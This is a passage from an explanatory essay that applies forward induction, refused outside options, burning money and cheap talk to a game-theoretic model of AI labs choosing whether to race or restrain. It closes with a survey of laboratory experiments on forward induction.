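After entry, racing is worth 2 + *p* to Lab 1, where *p* is the probability it gives to Lab 2 restraining. As in the plain coordination game, Lab 1 prefers racing only if *p* is below two thirds, so if it enters to race, it expects less than 2.67. An outside option worth more than 2.67 therefore rules out entering to race, even if the option is worth less than 3, the most that racing could yield.

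| Value of the option | Lab 1 enters and races if *p* is | Lab 1 enters and restrains if *p* is | What entry tells Lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | below 67% | above 67% | Nothing |
| 2.5 | between 50% and 67% | above 67% | Lab 1 thinks restraint more likely than not |
| 2.8 | never | above 70% | Lab 1 will restrain |
| 3.5 | never | above 87.5% | Lab 1 will restrain |
| 4.5 | never | never | Lab 1 does not enter |

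The forward induction inference fails when the outside option is worth 2.5. A lab that thinks its rival is 60% likely to restrain expects 2.6 from entering and racing, 2.5 from staying out and 2.4 from entering and restraining. Lab 2 can therefore explain entry as the first move of a race and race in reply.

Turning down a better outside option sends a clearer signal, but Lab 1 needs more trust in Lab 2 to do it. If the option is worth 3.5, Lab 1 has to be 87.5% sure that Lab 2 will follow the forward induction argument and restrain, compared with 67% in the plain coordination game. If Lab 2 races instead, Lab 1 gets 0.

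The value the outside option must exceed also depends on the prize for racing alone. If that prize is 3.5 instead of 3, the option must be worth more than 3.2, and as the prize approaches 4, the required value approaches 4 as well, the payoff from mutual restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone pays 5, entry instead signals an intention to race. Restraint is dominated there, so a lab would give up an outside option worth 3.5 only if it hoped to race against a rival that restrained. Lab 2 would race, so Lab 1 would do better to stay out.

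### What could play this part for an AI developer

In a hypothetical example, a government offers a company near the frontier a safe, profitable ten-year contract to run existing AI systems, on condition that the company stops developing new ones. The company turns it down and joins a verification scheme with its main rival, in which inspectors report once a year on what both labs have trained. Either lab could still race for a year before the report came out. If the rival knows that the contract was worth more than the company could expect to gain from that year of racing, it can conclude that the company intends to hold back.

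The lost contract is the evidence that a lab does not plan to race. Joining the scheme proves little by itself, since a lab that planned to race would do the same if it gave up nothing. The loss also has to be permanent, because a lab that could still sign the contract a month later has given up very little.

The illustration needs an alternative worth more than racing and less than mutual restraint, and most frontier developers may not have one. A company whose investors expect it to win the race would need an extraordinary offer. (Burning money is a related device that needs no outside offer, because the lab simply destroys some of its own payoff.)

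### Attempts at a general definition

In *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2001) credit Elon Kohlberg with the earliest example of forward induction they know of. Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens developed the idea in 1986. They objected to treating a subgame as a separate game, because the play leading up to it is "a very specific form of preplay communication" (quoted in Hauk and Hurkens, 1999, *On Forward Induction and Evolutionary and Strategic Stability*).

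Kohlberg and Mertens proposed a test called strategic stability, which, roughly speaking, requires a set of equilibria to survive every pattern of tiny mistakes, while Selten's test requires an equilibrium to survive only one. Suppose Lab 1 usually restrains after entering by accident. Lab 2 would then restrain on seeing an entry, so Lab 1 would want to enter on purpose. Staying out does not survive this pattern, so it is not stable.

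Eric van Damme put the idea more directly in 1989, in *Stable equilibria and forward induction*. Hauk and Hurkens restate his rule as saying that if exactly one of the equilibria after entry gives the entrant more than its outside option, rational players should enter and play that equilibrium. The labs' game has three equilibria after entry, worth 4, 2.67 and 2 to Lab 1, and the middle one is the knife edge between the other two. If the outside option is worth 3.5, only mutual restraint gives Lab 1 more, so the rule selects it. If the option is worth 2.5, two equilibria give Lab 1 more, so the rule does not apply.

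Van Damme also found a game in which staying out is stable although his rule rejects it. Hauk and Hurkens showed that none of the known versions of strategic stability always agrees with the rule. Jeroen Swinkels's evolutionary concept always agrees with the rule, though it does not rely on clever inference.

They also think the rule applies to slightly too many games. In their counterexample, the outside option is worth 37.5 and the three equilibria after entry pay the entrant about 37.7, 37.3 and 33. Only the 37.7 equilibrium beats the option, and in it both players choose at random among three moves. Even if the second player correctly reads the entrant's intention, it is indifferent among its three moves, and two of them leave the entrant with 25 or less, so the entrant should stay out. The labs' game does not have this problem, because a lab that expects restraint has a single best reply.

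A more general definition comes from Govindan and Wilson (2009), in *On Forward Induction*. To test an outcome, they first ask which strategies are relevant to it. A strategy is relevant if it is an optimal reply in at least one equilibrium that produces the outcome. The outcome satisfies forward induction if some equilibrium produces it in which players, wherever relevant strategies could explain what they have seen, believe only in relevant strategies. (The equilibria are "weakly sequential", which means that each player's plan has to be optimal, given its beliefs, at every point the plan itself does not rule out.)

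The outcome in which Lab 1 stays out for a payoff of 3.5 fails the forward induction test. Staying out is optimal for Lab 1 as long as Lab 2 would restrain after entry with a probability of at most 87.5%. At exactly 87.5%, entering and restraining is as good as staying out, so that strategy is relevant, whereas entering and racing is never as good and so is not relevant. After entry, Lab 2 must therefore expect Lab 1 to restrain and will restrain too, but then Lab 1 would rather enter.

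### Drawing the same game differently

Govindan and Wilson prove that, in a large class of two-player games, forward induction follows from a weaker assumption and need not be added separately to backward induction. An outcome satisfies forward induction if it is a sequential equilibrium outcome (a slightly stricter relative of perfect Bayesian equilibrium) in every game tree that gives the players the same real choices. The theorem requires payoffs without coincidental ties. In an earlier draft, Wilson and Govindan describe this work as an examination of a conjecture by John Hillas and Kohlberg.

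We can give Lab 1 one more choice in the labs' game, a lottery that pays the sure 3.5 with probability 0.9 and otherwise puts Lab 1 into the game with a plan to restrain. This doesn't change the game in substance, because Lab 1 could already randomize this way. We can then redraw the tree so that Lab 1 first decides whether to take the 3.5 outright and, if it declines, chooses between the lottery, entry with restraint and entry with racing. Lab 2 sees only whether Lab 1 ends up in the game.

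Once Lab 1 has declined the outside option, the lottery is worth at least 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15 and racing is worth at most 3, so a rational Lab 1 would not race. This follows from ordinary reasoning about the rest of the game. Lab 2 therefore expects restraint and restrains, and Lab 1 enters. Anyone who accepts sequential equilibrium and thinks that adding a redundant lottery should not change the answer has to reject the outcome in which Lab 1 stays out.

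### What Lab 2 has to believe

Battigalli and Siniscalchi approach forward induction by asking what a player believes after a surprise. Suppose Lab 2 starts with the beliefs of the staying-out equilibrium, that Lab 1 is rational and that Lab 1 expects Lab 2 to race. Together these beliefs imply that Lab 1 will stay out, so when Lab 1 enters, Lab 2 has to give up one of them.

If Lab 2 still believes that Lab 1 is rational, it should infer that Lab 1 expected restraint, and show restraint itself. If Lab 2 decides that Lab 1 is irrational, it can expect Lab 1 to do anything, including race. Subgame perfection permits either conclusion.

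Battigalli and Siniscalchi say that a player strongly believes something if it is certain of it at the start and remains certain until the evidence contradicts it. In the labs' game, forward induction requires that both labs be rational and that Lab 2 strongly believe that Lab 1 is rational. These assumptions are enough for Lab 2 to restrain if Lab 1 enters. For Lab 1 to enter, it must also be certain from the start that Lab 2 is rational and holds this strong belief.

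They avoid calling any version of forward induction the right one, and offer their result as a way for others to judge whether the assumptions are plausible in a given case. We have reasons to doubt each assumption for AI developers.

### Does Lab 2 know the payoffs?

Forward induction requires Lab 2 to know what Lab 1 gave up, but companies do not publish their rejected offers in full. Suppose Lab 2 thinks there is a 20% chance that Lab 1's option was really worth only 1.5, perhaps because the government was about to cancel the contract, and that such a lab would enter and race. If every lab with a good option enters and restrains, 20% of entrants are racers. Lab 2 can tolerate up to a third, so it restrains. But if only a quarter of the labs with good options enter, half of all entrants are racers, and Lab 2 should race.

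Lab 2 also has to know how much Lab 1 values racing alone. A lab that secretly values it at 5 would give up 3.5 if it expected Lab 2 to respond with restraint. The more likely Lab 2 is to draw the forward-induction inference, the more such a lab can expect to gain by exploiting it.

### Was the entry a mistake?

The oldest objection to forward induction is that a surprising move may be a mistake. In the equilibrium where Lab 1 stays out, Lab 2 would treat entry as a mistake and expect Lab 1 to go on to race. The rules of the game allow this interpretation.

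Lab 2's best response to entry depends on how common mistaken and deliberate entry are. Suppose Lab 2 thinks that one lab in 50 would enter by mistake and then race, while one in 100 would enter after thinking the argument through. Two thirds of entrants would then have entered by mistake, and Lab 2 should race. If one lab in 20 would enter deliberately, only about 29% of entrants would have entered by mistake, and Lab 2 should restrain. The reasoning is circular, because Lab 1 enters deliberately only if it expects Lab 2 to infer that its entry was deliberate, and Lab 2 infers this only if it thinks enough labs enter for that reason.

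A board would hardly refuse a ten-year contract, or spend billions on data centres, by accident, but it might do so because it overestimated its chances of winning the race. In that case, it entered deliberately and intends to race.

### Does Lab 1 have a plan?

Forward induction here assumes that Lab 1 is a single decision-maker that had already planned its second move when it made its first. In a company, the people who refuse a contract may not be the ones who set the pace of research a year later, and governments change too.

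Lab 1 may enter sincerely planning to restrain and still end up racing. Once it has entered, it can no longer take the outside option of 3.5, and only the ordinary coordination game remains. Its plan then depends on its confidence that Lab 2 will restrain too. If a rumour about Lab 2 lowers that confidence below two thirds, Lab 1 will race.

Some players may not reason far enough ahead to have such a plan. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) studies players who think only a few steps ahead in a similar game with an outside option. If the entrant initially believes its rival's moves are equally likely, the prediction reverses when the option's value crosses 2.5, whereas the prediction for players who reason without limit is the same above and below that value.

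In the labs' game, a lab that assigns equal probability to its rival's two actions would race after entering, with an expected payoff of 2.5. If its outside option were worth 2.4, it would enter, so Lab 2 should take entry as a warning that the entrant may race. If the option were worth 3.5, such a lab would stay out, so Lab 2 could at least infer from entry that the entrant had reasoned more carefully about Lab 2's choice.

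Shared assumptions can also block the inference. In an example from Battigalli and Siniscalchi, the second player is certain from the start that no rational opponent would enter. If the first player enters anyway, the second can only conclude that the entrant is irrational, so staying out is again consistent with forward induction. Battigalli and Friedenberg show more generally, in *Context-Dependent Forward Induction Reasoning*, that outcomes forward induction would otherwise eliminate can return if the setting leads players to rule out some beliefs in advance. If everyone in an industry assumes that no sane company trusts a competitor, rivals may read a costly gesture of trust as incompetence.

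### When the two kinds of induction conflict

Philip Reny devised a game in which forward and backward induction imply opposite choices for a player. Two labs take turns, and each can stop the game or let it go on.

| How the game ends | Lab 1 gets | Lab 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 stops at step 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Lab 2 stops at step 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Lab 1 stops at step 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lab 2 stops at step 4 | 0 | 3 |
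| Nobody stops | 4 | 0 |

By backward induction, Lab 2 would stop at step 4 to get 3 instead of 0. Lab 1 would therefore stop at step 3 to get 2 instead of 0, so Lab 2 would stop at step 2 to get 2 instead of 1, and so Lab 1 stops at step 1 to get 3 instead of 1.

Suppose Lab 1 continues anyway. Under backward induction, Lab 2 still expects Lab 1 to stop at step 3, so Lab 2 should stop now and take 2. But Lab 1 has already turned down 3, and it could get no more than 2 if it planned to stop at step 3. Its choice makes sense only if it hopes to get 4, in which case it would also continue at step 3. Under forward induction, Lab 2 should therefore continue and collect 3 at step 4.

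Lab 1 should stop at step 1 under either argument, so the two forms of induction differ only in how Lab 2 should respond to a move that neither predicts. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that in any game where everyone sees every move and no player is indifferent between two endings, players who repeatedly apply strong belief in each other's rationality reach the backward induction outcome.

In the outside-option game, the labs move simultaneously after entry, and the solution concepts differ on the outcome itself. Forward induction selects mutual restraint, while subgame perfection also allows Lab 1 to stay out. Risk dominance, applied to the subgame after entry, favours racing. Van Damme warns that the requirements for a self-enforcing equilibrium may easily conflict.

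## Burning money to select the restrained equilibrium

In the game with the outside option, Lab 1 turned down a valuable contract, which showed that it meant to restrain. Most labs have no such contract. They could promise to restrain, or they could burn money to show that they are serious. In theory, a lab that can burn money can sometimes secure mutual restraint without burning any.

### Why a promise may prove nothing

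Suppose Lab 1 announces before the coordination game that it will restrain. Lab 1 wants Lab 2 to restrain whether or not the announcement is sincere, because Lab 2's restraint raises Lab 1's payoff from 0 to 4 if Lab 1 restrains and from 2 to 3 if it races. Lab 1 would make the same announcement either way, so Lab 2 learns nothing from it.

Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990 about a game with the same structure. Each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 7 if both play safe. If only one plays safe, that player gets 8 and the cooperator gets 0. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

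Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted the force of this argument but suspected that talk would work anyway. If Lab 1 expects Lab 2 to believe the promise, it does best to keep it, since restraint then yields 4 and racing yields 3. Farrell thought Aumann's argument was compelling if Lab 1 has already decided what to do when it speaks, but that the promise may affect the decision if Lab 1 speaks first. Schlag and Vida's (2015) theory of credible communication likewise treats talk about future plans separately from talk about past actions.

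Charness tested these ideas on students in Barcelona. One of his games is the labs' game with every payoff multiplied by 10 and then raised by 50. Without messages, 21% of pairs reached the equivalent of mutual restraint. When one player in each pair first told the other in writing what they intended to play, 84% did. In a riskier version of the game, when senders had to choose their move before writing the message, play became erratic and was not dramatically different from play without messages, as Farrell had expected. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them did.

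Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found more support for Aumann. Charness reports that when both players in their version of Aumann's game had promised to cooperate, they cooperated only 50% of the time, compared with 96% in a similar game where a player who plays safe does not care what the other does.

So promises can help, at least in experiments where students play for about ten dollars. But Aumann's argument is strongest when a player has already decided what to do before making a promise, and an AI company that announces restraint has often already planned its next training run. The stakes are also much larger, so a rival has more reason to ask for an action that a company intending to race would not take.

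### The option to burn money

In *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992), one player can publicly give up some of its own payoff before the game starts. The other player sees how much, and then both choose their moves at the same time. For an AI company, the closest equivalent is probably an irrevocable gift to a cause unrelated to AI. Spending on safety research that also improves the company's products would not count, because burning money must have no effect on the game other than lowering the company's own payoff.

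Under subgame perfection, the option to burn money need not change the outcome. However much Lab 1 burns, the two labs then play the same coordination game, with the amount burned subtracted from Lab 1's payoffs. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium of that game, so it is subgame perfect for Lab 1 to burn nothing and for both labs to race whatever Lab 1 burns. Each lab then gets 2.

Ben-Porath and Dekel instead repeatedly delete weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if another one never does worse and sometimes does better. They prove that only one outcome is left in a game with finitely many moves if the burner strictly prefers one outcome to all others, the other player's move in that outcome is its strict best reply, and the burner can burn any multiple of some small enough amount. The burner then burns nothing and gets its favourite outcome.

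The labs' game meets the payoff conditions. Lab 1 gets its highest payoff from mutual restraint, and if Lab 1 restrains, Lab 2 gets 4 from restraint and 3 from racing. The proof works if the amount burned is less than the difference between the burner's best and second-best payoffs, which is 4 − 3 = 1 here.

### An example with three amounts

Suppose Lab 1 can burn 0, 0.6 or 1.5. The table gives Lab 1's payoff for each plan, depending on how Lab 2 responds to the amount burnt. Burning does not affect Lab 2's payoffs.

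| Lab 1's plan | Lab 2 restrains | Lab 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Burn nothing and restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Burn nothing and race | 3 | 2 |
| Burn 0.6 and restrain | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| Burn 0.6 and race | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Burn 1.5 and restrain | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Burn 1.5 and race | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If Lab 1 races without burning anything, it gets at least 2. If it burns 1.5 and races, it gets at most 1.5, so it would never do that. If Lab 1 burns 1.5, Lab 2 can therefore conclude that Lab 1 will restrain, and Lab 2's best reply is to restrain too. Lab 1 can foresee this, so it can count on getting 2.5 by burning 1.5 and restraining.

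If Lab 1 burns 0.6 and races, it gets at most 2.4, which is less than the 2.5 it can count on. Lab 2 can therefore expect Lab 1 to restrain after a burn of 0.6 as well, and will restrain in return. Lab 1 can now count on 3.4 by burning 0.6.

If Lab 1 burns nothing and races, it gets at most 3, which is less than 3.4. So when Lab 2 sees that Lab 1 burnt nothing, it should still expect restraint. Both labs then restrain and get 4. Ben-Porath and Dekel point out that, strictly speaking, nobody sends a signal here. Lab 2 works out what Lab 1 will do from what Lab 1 could have done.

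Their general proof works down through smaller burns in the same way. Once the burner can count on its best payoff minus some amount, it would do worse to burn one step less and then make any move other than the one that can give its best payoff. This holds as long as the step is smaller than the difference between its best and second-best payoffs.

Burning money is closely related to refusing an outside option. Lab 1 can always get 2 by racing, so burning 1.5 and entering the game makes sense only if it expects the game to pay more than 3.5. Lab 2 would draw the same inference if Lab 1 had turned down a sure 3.5. In the outside-option game, the option had to be worth more than 2.67, so Lab 1 has to burn more than 0.67 for the burn to be convincing.

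A burn of 0.6 is slightly too small on its own, as the outside option worth 2.5 was. Lab 1 might expect a race if it burns nothing, but think that a burn of 0.6 would make Lab 2 65% likely to restrain. It would then get 2.05 by burning 0.6 and racing, slightly more than the 2 from racing without a burn. Lab 2 can rule out this plan only because Lab 1 could have burnt 1.5 instead.

### When Lab 1 can burn only one amount

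Suppose Lab 1 can burn nothing or 1.5. Lab 2 would still restrain after seeing a burn of 1.5, so Lab 1 can count on a payoff of 2.5. But racing without burning yields up to 3, so Lab 2 can no longer rule out that strategy, and the elimination stops there.

Three equilibria remain. In the first, Lab 1 burns nothing and both labs restrain, for 4 each. In the second, Lab 2 would race if Lab 1 burnt nothing, so Lab 1 burns 1.5 and both labs restrain, which leaves Lab 1 with 2.5 and Lab 2 with 4. In the third, Lab 1 burns nothing and each lab restrains with probability two thirds, as in the mixed equilibrium of the original game. Lab 1 then expects 2.67, slightly more than the 2.5 it could get by burning. In this third equilibrium, both labs race with probability 1/9, and exactly one races with probability 4/9.

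The option to burn money still helps, because a race that is certain to happen is no longer an equilibrium. Lab 1 would get only 2 from it and could get 2.5 by burning the money. But mutual restraint is no longer guaranteed, and Lab 1 may have to burn the money to get it.

A smaller amount would work better. Suppose Lab 1 can burn either nothing or 1.1. Burning 1.1 and racing pays at most 1.9, so Lab 2 restrains after a burn, and Lab 1 can get 2.9 by burning and restraining. Racing without burning could pay 3, but a lab prefers racing to restraint only when it expects less than 2.67 from racing, as in the outside-option game. Since this is below 2.9, Lab 1 will not race without burning. Lab 2 therefore restrains when Lab 1 burns nothing, and both labs restrain with no money burnt.

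| The only amount Lab 1 can burn | What Lab 1 can count on by burning it | What forward induction implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Nothing extra | Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both still possible |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | Both restrain and Lab 1 burns nothing |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | Both restrain, with or without a burn, or both randomize |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | Burning is never worthwhile |

In the labs' game, any single amount between 0.67 and 1.33 gives the result in the second row. Some other games have no such amount. In an example from Ben-Porath and Dekel, two players get 90 each if they coordinate on one move, 72 each if they coordinate on the other, and nothing otherwise. A player has to burn at least 32 to prove it will make the better move, which leaves it with at most 58. Since that is less than 72, the other player can't rule out the worse move when nobody burns anything. If the burner can also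 choose smaller amounts, the theorem applies and both players get 90.

Lab 1 also needs a choice of more amounts to burn as racing alone becomes more attractive. If the payoff from racing alone is 3.5 instead of 3, no single amount is enough, but two amounts, such as 0.6 and 1.3, are. At 3.9, Lab 1 needs at least ten. A company can probably give away almost any sum, but its rival has to follow a longer argument with each added option.

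The theorem also assumes that each player has finitely many moves, whereas a lab can choose any speed of development. In another of Ben-Porath and Dekel's examples, two players each choose a number from 0 to 1. If the numbers match, each player gets that number, and otherwise both get nothing. If one player burns 0.3, the other can conclude only that the first will choose a number above 0.3. Every equilibrium of the original game therefore survives, including the one where both choose 0. Ben-Porath and Dekel recover their result by treating the continuous game as the limit of games with finitely many moves.

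### The power of money that nobody burns

It is hard to believe that an option Lab 1 doesn't use could decide the outcome. Almost any company can give money away at any time, so if the option alone were enough, companies with payoffs like these should already trust each other. The result is even stranger when the players prefer different equilibria. Ben-Porath and Dekel's opening example has two equilibria, one giving the first player 5 and the second 1, and the other giving them 1 and 5. If only the first player can burn 2, she gets her preferred equilibrium without burning anything.

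Van Damme proposed a similar example before Ben-Porath and Dekel. He wrote in *Stable equilibria and forward induction* that accepting Kohlberg and Mertens's stable equilibria, which reflect some of this reasoning, might require essential changes to a large part of game theory.

The long chain of reasoning is the most doubtful part. In the example with three amounts, Lab 2 restrains when it sees no burn because it thinks Lab 1 could have counted on 3.4. That depends on how Lab 2 would have interpreted a burn of 0.6, which depends on how it would have interpreted a burn of 1.5. Neither burn happens, so neither lab gets any evidence about how the other would have reacted. The title of one paper on the subject, *How burning money requires a lot of rationality to be effective*, fairly describes the problem.

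Lab 1 can make the argument shorter by actually burning 1.5. Lab 2 then only has to notice that a lab planning to race would have done better to keep its money. Lab 1 ends up with 2.5 instead of 4, which is still more than the 2 it would get in a race. The burn may contradict the prediction that Lab 1 would burn nothing, but Lab 2 can explain it by supposing that Lab 1 is rational and doubted that Lab 2 would trust it without the burn.

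Lab 1 still takes a risk. If the labs would otherwise race, burning 1.5 and restraining is worthwhile only if Lab 1 is more than 87.5% sure that Lab 2 will draw the right conclusion. A burn of 0.7 requires only 67.5% confidence, but Lab 2 may not understand it. The argument behind the smaller burn is subtler, because Lab 2 has to consider what Lab 1 would need to believe in order to race.

Ben-Porath and Dekel cite Ariel Rubinstein's observation that people do not regard some costly signals, such as burning money, as relevant to the game. If a company gave a billion dollars to a museum, its competitors would probably think of publicity or taxes before its training plans. The company could explain what the gift meant when it made it, and the cost would give competitors some reason to believe the explanation. According to Charness, Sjaak Hurkens showed in 1996 that if only one player can send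 messages and the messages are costly, that player must get its preferred outcome, even if the cost is tiny. Hurkens's result also assumes players who reason carefully, but it suggests that a company should not burn money without explaining why.

### Weak dominance

The argument eliminates strategies that are only weakly dominated, which is a stronger step than eliminating those that always do worse. If Lab 1 never burns 1.5, Lab 2 loses nothing by planning to race after such a burn. Lab 2 has a reason to drop this plan only if it assigns some probability to every strategy of Lab 1 that the argument has not yet eliminated. Otherwise, Lab 1 cannot count on getting the 2.5.

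This objection matters less when the labs move in sequence, because Lab 2 can decide after it sees the burn and does not need a plan for an event it considers impossible. If Lab 2 then thinks Lab 1 is rational, restraint is strictly better for Lab 2, which gets 4 instead of 3. As in the outside-option game, the remaining question is whether Lab 2 would still think Lab 1 is rational after a surprise.

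The order in which analysts delete weakly dominated strategies can also change the answer. Ben-Porath and Dekel's result holds whether analysts start with one player or delete for both players at once, as long as they delete all of a player's weakly dominated strategies at each stage. It also holds with strategic stability in place of iterated deletion.

### When both labs can burn

If Lab 1 can burn money, Lab 2 usually can too. Ben-Porath and Dekel study a game with the same structure as the labs' game. Each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 6 if both are cautious. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the cautious player gets 7. Both players simultaneously choose whether to burn 1.5, see what the other did, and then choose their moves. The elimination now removes very little. Even the outcome where both burn the money and then play cautiously survives, which leaves each with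 4.5 instead of the 6 they could have had without burning.

Each player might burn money because it expects cooperation only if it alone burns. If both burn, neither knows how to interpret the other's choice. Letting them burn other amounts does not help.

If the players burn money in turn, the last one has the most power, because it can still use its own option to get its favourite outcome whatever the first has burnt. In the labs' game, this should do no harm, because both labs like mutual restraint best. The advantage matters when the labs disagree about who should benefit. For example, they might agree that only one of them should develop a dangerous system, slowly and under inspection, but each might want to be that lab.

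Ben-Porath and Dekel show that a rival who can burn money can also undermine the signal a player sends by refusing an outside option. Suppose Player 1 can take a sure 2 or enter a game with two equilibria, one paying 5 to her and 1 to Player 2, and the other paying 1 to her and 5 to him. By entering, Player 1 normally shows that she expects the 5. But if Player 2 can burn 2 after she enters, he can show that he will insist on the equilibrium that pays him 5, which would leave him with 3. Even if he burns nothing, Player 1 should expect him to insist, because giving in would pay him at most 1, less than the 3 he could get by burning. She therefore expects only 1 from entering and takes the sure 2.

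Ben-Porath and Dekel conclude that signalling future actions is problematic in practice, whereas signalling a fixed characteristic is often possible. A rival can counter a plan by announcing a conflicting one, but it has no reason to object to a fact that the sender cannot change. For AI companies, the most realistic solution would be to agree on who may burn money as a signal and when. But companies that could negotiate such an agreement might be able to negotiate restraint directly.

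### What the loss means to the lab

The theorem assumes both players know exactly how much the burnt money cost the burner. But Lab 2 sees only the size of a gift, and Lab 1 may get some of it back through tax relief, good publicity or friendlier regulators. Suppose a gift worth 1.5 costs Lab 1 only 0.5. If Lab 1 thinks Lab 2 is 60% likely to restrain after seeing the gift, giving and then racing is worth 2.6 − 0.5 = 2.1, more than the 2 it gets from racing without the gift. So Lab 2 can't be sure that a lab that gives 1.5 will restrain.

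Lab 1 can make up for some uncertainty by giving more, but it gains nothing by burning more than 2, because it would then be no better off than in a race. Lab 1's real loss has to be more than 0.67 to convince Lab 2 directly. A gift can therefore work on its own only if Lab 2 is sure that Lab 1 loses at least a third of the gift's apparent value.

Differences in wealth cause a similar problem. A billion dollars might be a crippling loss for a small company and a minor expense for a large one, and the value of winning the race may differ just as much. Companies could reduce the uncertainty about their wealth by publishing their accounts, but outsiders could not verify how much a founder cares about winning.

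### Prisoner's dilemmas and hidden racers

Burning money cannot select restraint in the prisoner's dilemma, where a lab that races alone gets 5. If Lab 1 burns 1.5 and Lab 2 shows restraint, Lab 1 gets 3.5 from racing and 2.5 from restraint. If Lab 2 races instead, Lab 1 gets 0.5 from racing and −1.5 from restraint. Racing is better in both cases, and this holds for any amount burnt, because burning money reduces all of Lab 1's payoffs equally. Lab 2 also does better by racing, so both labs race and Lab 1 should keep its money.

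The theorem does not apply because Lab 1's favourite outcome is to race while Lab 2 restrains, and Lab 2's best reply to racing is to race. If each lab instead deposited a bond of 1.5 with an outside body and lost it only if it raced, racing alone would pay 3.5, less than the 4 from mutual restraint. The prisoner's dilemma would then become a coordination game.

Lab 2 may not know Lab 1's payoffs. Suppose Lab 2 thinks that racing alone is worth 3 to Lab 1, when it is actually worth 5. If Lab 1 burns 1.5, Lab 2 infers that Lab 1 will restrain, and restrains too. Lab 1 then races and gets 3.5 instead of the 2 it would have got otherwise, while Lab 2 gets 0.

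A larger burn does not solve this problem, because Lab 1 would have to burn at least 3 to make the deception unprofitable, and a sincere lab would never burn more than 2. The same is true of any hidden prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone is worth more than 4 to the deceiver, it is willing to burn more than a sincere lab would.

In Michael Spence's model of the job market, by contrast, able workers can prove their ability by getting an education, even if it teaches them nothing useful, because education is less of a burden for them than for other workers. Ben-Porath and Dekel add wage bargaining to a version of this model. The less able worker gets no education and is paid just under what he is worth to the firm. The abler worker gets just enough education to stand out, and the firm infers from it both his ability and the wage he will insist on. Burning money costs a sincere lab as much as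 a deceptive one, so it cannot separate them in this way. To prove its sincerity, a lab would need to give up something worth more to a racer than to a lab that plans to show restraint.

### Burning money in models of AI races

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, burning money could matter only at intermediate risk, where racing and pacing are both equilibria. At the hazard of 0.9 in Fudenberg and Koh's example, joint pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and joint racing about 0.345. A firm that starts level with its rival can guarantee itself the racing value, so it would burn at most the difference, about 0.055. This is about 20 days' profit if the unit of time is a year, and about 20 months' profit if it is thirty years.

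A firm that can see its rival's progress immediately has less need for such a signal, because it can respond as soon as the rival speeds up. Burning money might be more useful when new systems stay hidden for a while. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the detection lag is 0.25 (three months if time is in years). A firm that raced in secret against a pacing rival, which would race for ever once it found out, would get about 0.377 per unit of profit from the date when the firms' new work is first released. If it burnt more than 0.032 in the same units and then raced in secret, it would do worse than if it had raced from the start without burning anything. A rival that sees it burn between 0.032 and 0.055 can therefore conclude that it does not plan this kind of secret race. At a lag of about 0.61, the longest at which pacing can be an equilibrium, the lower limit reaches the upper one,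 so no useful amount is left.

The lag also widens the range of hazards where a signal might help. Fudenberg and Koh show that joint racing is a Nash equilibrium outcome at any positive lag, even when the hazard is high, although it may not pass stricter tests.

In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping at once and racing for ever are both equilibria when the firms have intermediate trust in each other's rationality. Suppose each firm in Fudenberg and Koh's example thinks the other is 13% likely to be rational, and the detection rate is 0.5. If a rational rival would stop at once, stopping is worth about 1.95 per unit of current profit, and continuing until news of a stop arrives is worth about 1.73. Racing for ever against a rival that also races is worth 1.18.

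A firm that burnt more than 0.56 and then waited for news would get less than 1.18, so its rival could conclude that it planned to stop without waiting. Burning would be worthwhile up to about 0.77. If the unit of time is a year, these limits are about seven and nine months' profit. But the burn would affect only a rational rival, and at this level of trust the rival is far more likely to be the type that never stops, which would carry on regardless.

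These calculations show only how large a burn would have to be in the examples. Fudenberg and Koh do not include burning money in either paper, and no published model of an AI race seems to apply forward induction. Some models deal with multiple outcomes by studying how strategies spread through a population. The evolutionary model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, for example, includes players who always develop safely, players who never do, and two kinds who respond to their opponent.

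*To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race as a two-player game that lasts for a number of development rounds. Players sometimes compare their results with another player's and are more likely to copy that player's strategy if the other has done better. A strategy is risk-dominant in this model if one player using it is more likely to convert a whole population than one player using the opposite strategy is to convert it back.

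In a large population, this is equivalent to the coin-toss test for risk dominance, so imitation favours racing in the labs' game. Forward induction with burnt money favours restraint with the same payoffs. It assumes that each lab considers why its rival acted as it did, whereas imitators look only at who did better.

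## Experiments on forward induction and on AI race games

Since the early 1990s, economists have run laboratory experiments to test whether real players reason by forward induction, mostly with volunteers who play for small sums. More recently, researchers have run AI race games, first with people and then with language models.

### An outside option for one player

Cooper, De Jong and colleagues (1992), in *Forward induction in coordination games*, gave one player in a stag hunt an outside option. When the option paid more than the inefficient equilibrium and the player turned it down, most pairs went on to reach the efficient equilibrium, which corresponds to mutual restraint in an AI race. Forward induction predicts this result, but people who turn down a sure payoff may also be more trusting than average and might have cooperated anyway. The other player's choices are a clearer test,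 because that player was not selected for turning down a sure payoff.

A year later the same economists tested a harder game, the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different equilibria, as in Ben-Porath and Dekel's opening example. If one player turns down a good enough outside option, forward induction implies that the other should play the equilibrium the first player prefers.

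*Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1993) found only limited support for forward induction. Without an outside option, pairs reached one of the two equilibria less than 42% of the time. Giving one player the option changed how people played, but Cooper and colleagues concluded that it also created a focal point, an outcome that players expect because it stands out. The fact that only one player had the option was enough to make her favourite equilibrium the more obvious one.

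A focal point of this kind would be of little help to two labs that both like mutual restraint best. Singling out one lab doesn't point to either equilibrium, so Lab 2 would have to work out what Lab 1's refusal meant.
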